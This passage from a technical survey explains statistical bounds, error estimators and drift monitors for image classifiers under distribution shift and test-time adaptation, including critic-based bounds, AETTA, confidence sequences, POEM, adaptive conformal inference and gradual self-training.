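3. Assume that Δ(h, y*) ≤ Δ(h, h′). In other words, the true labels hurt the model no more than they would if the critic were right about everything.
4. Measure the source error and the discrepancy on held-out data, and use Hoeffding's inequality to allow for chance.

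With n_S labelled source examples and n_T unlabelled target inputs, the result holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

target error ≤ observed source error + observed Δ(h, h′) + √( (n_S + 4n_T) ln(1/δ) / (2 n_S n_T) ).

With 10,000 examples of each kind and δ = 0.05, the last term, which allows for sampling error, is 2.7 points. With only 500 target inputs, as a small hospital might have, it is still a modest 6.0 points.

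In the two-state example, with the critic chosen from the same three rules and sampling error left out, the limits are:

| Rule | Source error | Largest increase in disagreement | Limit | Actual target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 21.2% | 60 points | 81.2% | 78.8% |
| Always 1 | 78.8% | 0 points | 78.8% | 21.2% |
| Copy X | 2% | 60 points | 62% | 2% |

The class-wide divergence gave limits of 85.2%, 142.8% and 66%. The limit for "always 1" improves the most, because no other rule disagrees with it more often on the target than on the source, and the discrepancy keeps the sign of that difference. "Copy X" still gets a poor limit because the critic "always 0" disagrees with it much more often on the target.

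For image networks, the critics are linear classifiers that take either the network's last-layer features or its final scores as input. A richer set of critics is more likely to contain one as damaging as the true labels, but it also raises the limit. When Rosenfeld and Garg restricted the critics to fewer and fewer combinations of features, the limits fell and eventually became wrong.

The training matters too, because a badly trained critic makes the limit look better than it should. To make the critic disagree on a target input, they minimise

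ln( 1 + exp( critic's score for the model's class − average of its other scores ) ).

This loss is convex in the scores, so it is easier to minimise than earlier alternatives. With one of those alternatives, the average discrepancy on held-out data was 0.17, compared with 0.33 with this loss. The resulting limits would have been 16 points lower on average, without justification.

### How often the bound held

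Rosenfeld and Garg tested the bound at δ = 0.01 on 11 image benchmarks. They reported results separately for networks whose training had made source and target features hard to tell apart ("aligned" in the table). Coverage is the share of shifts where the true error did not exceed the predicted error.

| Method | Coverage | Coverage, aligned | Average gap from true error | Average shortfall when the predicted error was too low |
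|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.0% | 3.3% | 10.9 points | 11.9 points |
| Change in confidence | 16.7% | 1.7% | 10.6 | 12.4 |
| ATC | 28.9% | 13.3% | 6.7 | 8.2 |
| Critic using features | 100% | 100% | 28.1 | 0 |
| Critic using scores | 98.9% | 75.0% | 14.9 | 0.1 |

The last two columns exclude the aligned networks. An estimator that erred equally often in both directions would have a coverage of about 50%, so the three confidence-based methods systematically underestimate the error. The underestimate grows with the true error, and Baek and colleagues saw the same pattern in ATC.

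The critic gains reliability by making looser predictions. When it used features, it overstated the error by 28 points on average. Using scores instead halved the overstatement, and the bound still held on nearly every shift for ordinary networks.

One could instead add a safety margin to an estimator, as Rosenfeld and Garg did with ATC. They held out one dataset, chose a margin that gave 95% coverage on the others, and tested it on the held-out dataset. Coverage was 94.4%, and the average gap rose to 15.0 points, about the same as for the critic using scores. But when ATC's prediction was still too low, it was off by almost 9 points.

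### Why the bound is only "almost" provable

The title of Rosenfeld and Garg's paper calls the bounds "(almost) provable". The "almost" is there because of the assumption in step 3, that the critic is at least as damaging as the true labels. The sampling allowance is rigorous, but unlabelled inputs can't confirm this assumption. Apart from sampling error, the assumption is equivalent to the bound, so the theorem doesn't derive the bound from a weaker fact that a user could establish first.

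It restates the limit as a claim about labels, which is something people can judge. If the true labelling is a linear function of the features, the best linear critic makes the model look at least as bad as the true labels do. If it isn't, the claim is still plausible as long as nobody chose the labels to defeat the model. The claim also makes some failures predictable. For example, coverage drops to 75% with aligned features because they limit how far any critic can disagree with the model. TTA methods such as FOA also pull target features towards the source, so the same problem is a reason to be cautious with them.

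Rosenfeld and Garg later used target labels to check the assumption. Among shifts with at least 500 target examples, they confirmed it for 55.7% in the looser version, where the critic used features, but for only 25.7% when the critic used scores. The rest were inconclusive. The high coverage was measured on public benchmarks, and the 1% failure probability doesn't include the chance that a new shift violates the assumption.

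### Confidence after entropy minimisation

All these methods can be applied to an adapted model, but adaptation may have changed the outputs they rely on. Tent lowers the entropy of predictions, which generally raises confidence whether the predictions are right or wrong. In the earlier example of an image with raw scores of 2, 1 and 0, one step raised the top probability from 0.67 to 0.75. The top class stayed the same, so accuracy did not change, but the average-confidence estimate would have risen by 8 percentage points. ATC has the same problem if its threshold was set before the update, because more images now exceed it. Refitting the threshold requires running labelled source examples through the adapted model.

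How much adaptation harms confidence-based error estimates depends on whether accuracy rises as much as confidence. Kim, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line*, measured the gap between average confidence and true accuracy before and after adaptation. On CIFAR-10-C, Tent reduced the gap from 17.4 to 7.7 points. On ImageNet-C, a version of EATA without its penalty against forgetting increased it from 17.3 to 34.4 points, even though the same adaptation cut the error rate from 80.4% to 56.6%.

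When adaptation fails, a model's confidence can rise as its accuracy falls. Lee, Chottananurak and colleagues (2024), in *AETTA*, observed this when they ran Tent on a stream of CIFAR-100-C images that passed through 15 corruptions. The predictions also concentrated on a few classes. As an estimate of accuracy, average confidence was off by 58 points for Tent in this test and by 77 for EATA.

### Stronger lines after adaptation

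Agreement between models worked much better. Kim and colleagues tested seven adaptation methods on nine kinds of shift, with more than 40 network architectures. Before adaptation, networks with 92–95% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images ranged from 10% to 50% on images with Gaussian noise. A linear fit between results on clean and noisy images had an R² of 0.39 for accuracy and 0.18 for agreement. After adaptation with Tent, both relationships were almost perfectly linear. On Camelyon17, where Baek and colleagues' method had failed, R² rose to 0.97 for both, and the average estimation error fell from 13.5 to 2.3 percentage points.

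Their explanation starts with a case where the line is exact. Suppose the features of two classes have normal distributions with means μ and −μ and covariance Σ. A linear classifier with weights θ then has accuracy

Φ( θ·μ / √(θᵀΣθ) ).

If the shift multiplies the means by α and the standard deviations by γ, it multiplies the quantity in brackets by α/γ for every classifier, so all the accuracies lie on a line with that slope. For example, a slope of 0.75 turns 95% accuracy into 89%. If the shift changes the direction of the means or the shape of the covariance, the factor differs between classifiers and the accuracies no longer lie on a line.

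Adaptation seems to remove those changes of direction and shape. On Gaussian noise, Tent raised the cosine similarity between source and target class means from 0.69 to 0.99, and between covariances from 0.75 to 0.97. The theory then predicted a slope of 0.75, and the measured slope was 0.78. The theory covers only the accuracy line, and Kim and colleagues offer no equivalent for agreement.

A strong line doesn't mean high accuracy. On ImageNet-C with shot noise, the adapted networks followed the line closely but were still about 40 points less accurate than on clean images. The improvement also has exceptions:

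- T3A, which changes only the final classifier, left R² at 0.80 for one line and 0.46 for the other on Gaussian noise.
- Networks with layer normalisation had less consistent lines after adaptation than those with batch normalisation.
- Models adapted with very small learning rates fell off the line. When Kim and colleagues used source accuracy to choose a learning rate for Tent on ImageNet-C, the chosen model was 9.7 points less accurate than the best one.

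The method also requires running labelled source data through several adapted models. About 5% of the original source data was enough, but a source-free deployment has no source data.

### Estimating accuracy during adaptation

AETTA, the method that Lee and colleagues propose, works with one adapted model and no source data. It uses dropout, which switches off random parts of a network, to produce slightly different copies of the model. For each batch, it goes through these steps:

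1. The adapted model classifies the images.
2. Ten dropout copies classify the same images, and AETTA records how often they disagree with the model.
3. AETTA averages the predicted probabilities over all the images and copies, and computes the entropy E of this average.
4. It estimates the error as disagreement × (E / ln K)⁻³, where K is the number of classes, and smooths the result over time.

The first two steps rely on a connection between disagreement and error. Suppose 90% of similarly trained networks classify an image as a lorry and 10% as a car, and that 90% of such images are lorries and the rest are cars. Two networks chosen at random disagree with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%. A single random network is also wrong with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%. The match requires the networks to be calibrated on the target data and the dropout copies to behave like independently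 trained networks.

The entropy factor corrects for collapse, when the copies agree on wrong answers. With ten classes and 20% disagreement, the estimated error is 20% if the predictions are spread evenly over all ten. If they are spread evenly over only five, the factor is 2.9 and the estimate rises to 59%. But if the copies agree completely, the disagreement is 0, so the estimate is 0 whatever the factor.

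The correction also assumes that the true classes are roughly balanced. In breast screening, where 1.7% of cases are cancers, a model with the right average probabilities would have a correction factor of more than 500. Disagreement on 0.2% of images would then imply an error of over 100%.

Lee and colleagues tested AETTA with six adaptation methods on the most severe corruptions, either adapting to each corruption separately or passing through all 15 in a stream. The average estimation errors, in percentage points, were:

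| Dataset | Confidence, separate | AETTA, separate | Confidence, stream | AETTA, stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 6.4 | 5.1 | 15.3 | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 25.4 | 8.6 | 40.7 | 5.7 |
| ImageNet-C | 21.7 | 9.6 | 19.7 | 9.2 |

AETTA did much worse than these averages in some cases. It was off by 20 points for EATA on separate CIFAR-100-C corruptions, and by 17 to 19 points on ImageNet-C for SoTTA, a method designed for noisy streams. Errors this large make AETTA unsuitable for detecting small harms, such as the one-point rise in error that Tent caused under mild blur.

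AETTA is more useful for catching large failures. Lee and colleagues used it to reset a model to its original weights whenever the estimated accuracy fell below a fixed level, such as 20%, or the last five estimates were lower than the five before. Over a stream of 15 corruptions, this raised average accuracy across the six methods by 11.7 points, compared with 8.7 for resetting exactly when the corruption changed. Tent and EATA, which had been collapsing, improved by 37 and 49 points and accounted for almost all the gain. SAR and two other methods that had been adapting successfully lost 5 to 6 points each, because the resets discarded useful updates.

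## Guarantees and alarms for a changing stream

AETTA doesn't limit how often it resets a healthy model. An alarm with such a limit has to work over a whole stream, but most of the bounds so far cover one fixed target and one decision.

Repeating a one-off bound after every batch causes several problems. The error can change during the stream. If the frequency of X = 1 in the two-state example rises steadily from 0.2 to 0.8 over a day, the error of "always 0" rises from 21.2% to 78.8%, and pooling the day's inputs gives an average of 50%, which matches the current error only around midday. Neighbouring inputs are also often correlated. TTA keeps changing the model, so an error measured this morning applies to a model that is no longer in use. The chance of at least one mistake also grows with the number of checks, and a limit that fails 5% of the time has a 99.4% chance of failing at least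 once in 100 independent checks.

### Limits that hold at every check

Dividing the 5% equally among the checks requires knowing in advance how many there will be. A confidence sequence removes this requirement by providing an interval for every sample size, with a 95% probability that all of them cover the true value. An ordinary 95% confidence interval has that coverage probability only at a single sample size chosen beforehand. With a confidence sequence, an operator can check the interval after every input and decide whether to stop.

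Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple version. Allow the check after t inputs a failure probability of δ/(t(t + 1)). These fractions of δ (1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on) add up to 1, so the total chance of failure never exceeds δ. The sampling allowance becomes

√( ln( t(t + 1)/δ ) / 2t ).

For δ = 0.05, this is 9.2 percentage points after 1,000 labelled inputs and 3.3 after 10,000. A single planned check would need only 3.9 and 1.2 points, respectively.

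The formula still works when the distribution moves, as long as the inputs are independent. The average observed loss then estimates the running risk, which is the average of the model's risks at each step so far. But the running risk changes slowly after a shift. Suppose "always 0" processes 900 source batches before the inputs jump to the target. Its running risk takes another 86 batches to rise 5 points above its source risk, so even someone who saw every label would have to wait that long to see the rise.

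### Monitoring an adapting model

Schirmer and colleagues use confidence sequences to decide when to stop TTA and take a model offline. Their monitor computes a lower limit on the running risk of the adapted models and an upper limit on the source risk of the original model. It raises an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper limit by more than a preset tolerance. If the running risk never exceeds the source risk by more than that tolerance, the chance of any alarm over the whole stream is at most the sum of the two limits' failure probabilities.

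With labels, this requires only independent inputs and a bounded loss. Without them, Schirmer and colleagues replace the loss with the model's uncertainty, defined as 1 minus the probability of its top class, and flag every prediction whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold. The error rate is then

share flagged − share flagged but right + share unflagged but wrong.

Unlabelled inputs reveal only the first term. To deal with the other two, the method assumes that, on average over the stream,

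flagged but right (target) ≤ flagged but right (source) + unflagged but wrong (target).

It follows that

running error ≥ average share flagged − share flagged but right (source).

Suppose a model flags 12% of source inputs, and 4% of all source inputs are flagged even though the model is right on them. If it later flags 40% of the stream, and at most 4% of the stream is flagged but correct, its running error is at least 36%.

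For the error rate, the assumption holds exactly when the limit does, because the true error exceeds the limit by the difference between the assumption's two sides. The same was true of Rosenfeld and Garg's critic method. In the two-state example, one version of "always 0" is 98% confident when X = 0 and 51% confident when X = 1, and a threshold can be set to flag X = 1. On the source, 0.4% of inputs are then flagged but predicted correctly. On the target, the rule flags 80% of inputs, so the supposed lower limit on the error is 80% − 0.4% = 79.6%, slightly above the actual error of 78.8%. A violation this small would not cause a false alarm here, but nobody could measure it without target labels.

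The monitor can also miss a large rise in error while the assumption holds. If the labels flip and the inputs keep their source frequencies, "copy X" flags the same share of inputs as before. The lower limit on its error stays at or below 2% while the actual error rises to 98%. The guarantee covers only false alarms, so the absence of an alarm puts no upper limit on the error.

Tent makes all predictions look more certain, so the monitor chooses a new threshold after every update. It runs 1,000 labelled source images through the adapted model and picks the threshold with the best F1 score for flagging errors. This adds computation and cannot be done in source-free deployments.

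Schirmer and colleagues tested the monitor with Tent, CoTTA, SAR and SHOT, which combines pseudo-labels with an entropy objective. They set the tolerance at 5 points and allowed a 20% chance of a false alarm.

| Stream | What happened to the error | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Clean ImageNet images | Stayed low | None |
| ImageNet-C, most severe Gaussian noise | Jumped at once | In under 25 batches of 32 |
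| School portraits from 1970–2013, model trained on 1930–1969 | Exceeded the threshold | Yes, about as promptly |
| Satellite images from 2015–2017, model trained on 2002–2014 | Rose but stayed below the threshold | None |

A simpler monitor that treated the average uncertainty as the loss never detected the problem with the portraits, and it raised a false alarm on clean images with CoTTA. The threshold-based monitor also caught a collapse that the team deliberately caused by running Tent with a very high learning rate. It failed under severe noise with methods that adapt only the final layer, such as T3A, until the team replaced uncertainty with the distance to the nearest class prototype.

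The team used test labels to check the assumption. It held for most time steps, with small violations early in the satellite stream. It failed throughout for the unadapted model under severe noise.

These settings are suited to detecting large failures. With 1,000 source labels, the paper's formula puts the upper limit on source error 6.1 points above the observed source error. With the 5-point tolerance added, the running error must be about 11 points above the observed source error before the monitor can raise an alarm. The monitor would therefore miss small harms like those under mild blur.

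### Betting against the hypothesis of no shift

Bar, Shaer and Romano (2024), in *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching*, test for a change in the entropy of a model's predictions instead of a rise in its error. Their method, POEM, treats the test as a series of bets:

1. Before release, the developer runs unlabelled source images through the model and records the entropies.
2. For each new image, POEM finds the rank u of its entropy among the recorded ones, as a number between 0 and 1. If nothing has shifted, u is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range.
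3. POEM multiplies an imaginary stake, which starts at 1, by 1 + ε(u − 0.5). It chooses ε, a number between −2 and 2, using only earlier images.

Without a shift, u averages 0.5, so the bet is fair and the stake is unlikely to grow much. Ville's inequality limits the chance that it ever reaches 20 to at most 5%, however often someone looks. If ε is 1 and every new image has a rank of 0.9, the stake grows by a factor of 1.4 each time and passes 20 at the ninth image.

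POEM also uses the bet to adapt the model. It changes the normalisation parameters so that the image's entropy moves towards the source entropy at rank

½εu² + (1 − ε/2)u.

With ε = 1 and u = 0.9, this rank is 0.855, so the update makes the model slightly more confident. With ε = 0, the rank stays the same and the model doesn't change. Tent, by contrast, lowers entropy even when the distribution hasn't shifted.

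On clean ImageNet images, ε stayed near zero, and POEM changed the network's parameters and calibration less than the other methods. On the most severe corruptions in ImageNet-C, POEM raised a vision transformer's accuracy from 51.7% to 67.4%, while EATA reached 64.1%. With a ResNet-50, POEM's lead over EATA was only 0.3 percentage points.

The paper's guarantee bounds regret, the shortfall from the best choice in hindsight. After t images, the logarithm of the stake is at most a constant times √t below what the best single value of ε would have achieved. POEM's bets are therefore nearly as good at detecting a lasting shift as the best constant bet, but the guarantee does not cover whether the updates reduce errors. Bar and colleagues leave to future work a theory of when entropy matching beats entropy minimisation.

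The test also detected the mildest change in brightness, although such a change may hardly affect accuracy. A change in class frequencies can trigger the test too and cause needless adaptation, as Bar and colleagues acknowledge. Conversely, a label flip leaves the entropies unchanged, so the stake doesn't tend to grow. Even after a real shift, the stake stops growing once the adapted model's entropies resemble the source's, whether or not the model's predictions are right.

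### Coverage when labels arrive after each prediction

A much stronger guarantee is possible when labels arrive after the predictions. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) uses conformal prediction, which returns a set of plausible answers instead of one. The usual version calibrates the size of these sets on past examples so that, say, 90% of the sets contain the true answer. This works if past and future examples are interchangeable, but a shift breaks that condition.

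Their method adjusts the sets after every answer. Let m be the miss rate for which the method currently calibrates its sets. If the goal is to miss 10% of the time, the update is

new m = m + γ × (0.1 − miss),

where miss is 1 if the last set left out the true answer and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.005, a miss lowers m by 0.0045 and makes the next set larger. Each success raises m by 0.0005, so nine successes cancel one miss.

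The guarantee follows from simple bookkeeping. Once m falls below 0, the set includes every possible answer and can't miss, so m rises again. Once m exceeds 1, the set is empty and always misses, so m falls. Since m can never move far outside the range from 0 to 1, the misses and successes must nearly balance. After T steps, starting from m = 0.1, the observed miss rate differs from 10% by at most

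(0.9 + γ) / (γT).

With γ = 0.005, the limit is 18.1 points after 1,000 steps and 1.8 points after 10,000. It holds for any sequence of data, including correlated inputs and flipped labels, and doesn't require measuring the shift.

The coverage guarantee is still only a long-run average, and it applies to the prediction sets, not to the underlying model's predictions. With two classes, a method could achieve 90% coverage by returning both labels nine times in ten and an empty set otherwise, which would give no information about the true label.

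The size of the shift matters again when Gibbs and Candès analyse how close coverage is to 90% at a single step. In a simplified model where the environment switches randomly between states, the gap depends on how far the ideal value of m moves from one step to the next. If it moves by 0.0001 on average, their formula limits the typical gap to about 12 percentage points, with the best γ and in the most favourable case. Measuring how far the ideal m moves also requires labels.

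Gibbs and Candès applied the method to stock-price volatility and to county vote totals from the 2020 US presidential election, with counties in eastern time zones reporting first. Coverage stayed close to 90% over local stretches of both streams, while coverage with a fixed m drifted well away from 90%. In both cases the true values arrived one by one. They leave delayed labels as an open problem, so the guarantee doesn't cover breast screening, where outcomes can take years.

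### Many small steps instead of one large one

Without labels, the speed of the shift can matter as much as its total size. Suppose one class is at −2 on a line, another is at +2, and a model's boundary is at 0. Each month both classes move 1 to the right. After three months they are at 1 and 5, so the old boundary assigns everything to the second class, and training on the resulting pseudo-labels can't recover the first. But a model that retrains on its pseudo-labels every month can still separate the classes. After the first month they are at −1 and 3, the old boundary still labels both correctly, and retraining moves it to 1. The next two months work the same way.

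This procedure is called gradual self-training. Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, tested it on identifying gender in photographs of American high school seniors. A network trained on photographs from 1905–1935 was 75% accurate on those from 1969–1973. Self-training directly on the later photographs raised accuracy to 77%, while working through the intervening years in order raised it to 84%. On handwritten digits rotated by up to 60 degrees, the direct method reached 33% and the gradual one 88%.

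Their theorem requires the class frequencies to stay the same and a linear classifier to separate the classes well at every stage. Let s be the furthest that any point in either class moves in one step, and let g be the margin, the distance that the classifier tries to keep between its boundary and the data. If s is smaller than g, then after one round of self-training

new loss ≤ 2/(1 − s/g) × old loss + lowest possible loss + sampling allowance.

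The loss here is never below the error rate. The factor is 4 when points move half the margin, and it never falls below 2, however small the steps. Over T steps, the full bound multiplies the initial loss by this factor T + 1 times. With an initial loss of 1%, unlimited data and a factor of 2, the bound is 64% after five steps and exceeds 100% after six. Kumar and colleagues construct a case in which the loss does grow exponentially, so a better proof alone can't remove the exponential growth.

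The theorem's condition limits how far each class moves, so nobody can check it from unlabelled inputs. The choice of distance matters too. In another experiment with the digits, each step replaced a further 5% of the upright images with rotated ones. The total variation between successive steps was small, but every replaced image had turned by about 55 degrees. Gradual self-training reached only 33.5% accuracy, about the same as the direct method.

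Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, replaced the exponential growth with a sum. With T steps, n examples per step and an average Wasserstein distance Δ between successive distributions, they prove that

target error ≤ source error + terms of order TΔ + T/√n + 1/√(nT),

leaving out logarithmic factors. TΔ is the length of the path from source to target. The distance covers inputs and labels together, so it also requires labels, and the unspecified constants prevent anyone from computing a numerical limit.

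This bound doesn't show that adapting helps. It relies mainly on a lemma that limits how much any fixed classifier's risk can change between two distributions when the loss and classifier vary smoothly. Applied to the unadapted model, the lemma bounds its target error by its source error plus a multiple of the direct distance from source to target, which is never longer than the path. The evidence that small steps help comes from Kumar and colleagues' theorem and from experiments. On four datasets, Wang and colleagues found that target error fell and then rose as they divided the shift into more steps.

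### Recovery after a shift

TTA methods usually take one gradient step per batch instead of retraining, so they need time to recover when the distribution changes. Zhou and colleagues define recovery complexity as the number of batches after a shift until the probability that excess risk exceeds ε falls to δ or less and stays there. The definition assumes that the distribution does not change again in the meantime.

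Their analysis assumes that the proxy and task gradients are aligned near the released model:

⟨∇ψ, ∇ℓ⟩ ≥ α ‖∇ℓ‖² − ζ.

Here α is the strength of the alignment and ζ allows for a systematic error in the proxy. The theory also assumes that the proxy loss has a single well-defined minimum nearby and that the updates stay in this neighbourhood. The alignment condition turns the earlier one-step test into an assumption about the whole stream, and checking it still requires labels.

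Correlated inputs slow recovery because they make the gradient noisier. If the dependence between batches i steps apart is at most ϱ^i, a batch of B images counts as only

B / C, with C = 1 + 4√ϱ / (1 − √ϱ).

For ϱ = 0.25, the square root is 0.5 and C is 5, so a batch of 200 counts as 40. For ϱ = 0.81, C is 37 and the same batch counts as about 5.

When ζ is zero, any method that sees only noisy proxy gradients needs at least a constant times

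C / (B α² ε)

batches in the worst case. A simple method that takes one gradient step per batch needs at most a constant times the same quantity multiplied by ln((Δ + ε)/ε), where Δ is now the largest size of a shift. Apart from the logarithm, the two limits match, so a cleverer update rule can't improve much on plain gradient steps without better feedback or further assumptions. Simulations of a one-dimensional problem confirmed that recovery time grows in proportion to 1/α² and 1/B.

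The size of the shift matters little in these formulas. With ε = 0.01, increasing Δ from 0.1 to 1 less than doubles the upper limit, while halving the alignment quadruples it. By this formula, the moderate class clustering that cut Tent's alignment on ImageNet-C from 0.171 to 0.090 would alone make recovery take 3.6 times as long.

The condition is stricter when the proxy is biased. The upper limit then applies only if ζ/(αμ) is at most εδ/2, where μ measures how sharply the losses curve. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, εδ/2 is 0.0025, so even a small systematic error can void the guarantee.

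To cover a whole stream, Zhou and colleagues add up the Wasserstein distances between successive distributions of inputs and labels to get a total, V. They can then approximate the stream by one that stays constant except for at most 2V/Δ shifts, rounded up. If V = 3 and Δ = 0.5, there are at most 12 shifts. V grows each time a car drives into or out of fog, even if the car ends in the same conditions it started in.

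If there are K shifts in T batches and each recovery takes τ batches, the share of batches with a probable excess risk above ε is at most

δ + (K + 1)τ / T.

With 12 shifts, 10,000 batches, a recovery time of 50 and δ = 0.05, the bound on the average probability of exceeding ε is 11.5%. A larger Δ reduces the number of shifts, but ε must exceed a fixed multiple of Δ, so the guarantee allows more excess risk. Δ must also be at least twice the largest single change in the stream. One sudden jump can therefore weaken the guarantee for every batch, while the same total change in small steps need not.

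The reference for excess risk in these results is the model that minimises the proxy loss on the current distribution within a fixed distance of the released parameters, rather than the unadapted model or perfect predictions. If ζ is zero, that model also has the lowest task loss within that distance, but that loss can still be high. Suppose that updates in the two-state example could choose only between "always 0" and "always 1". A method that settled on "always 1" would have no excess risk on the target but would still be wrong 21.2% of the time, compared with 2% for "copy X". Bounding total error from a limit on excess risk would require knowing the reference model's error, which takes target labels to measure.
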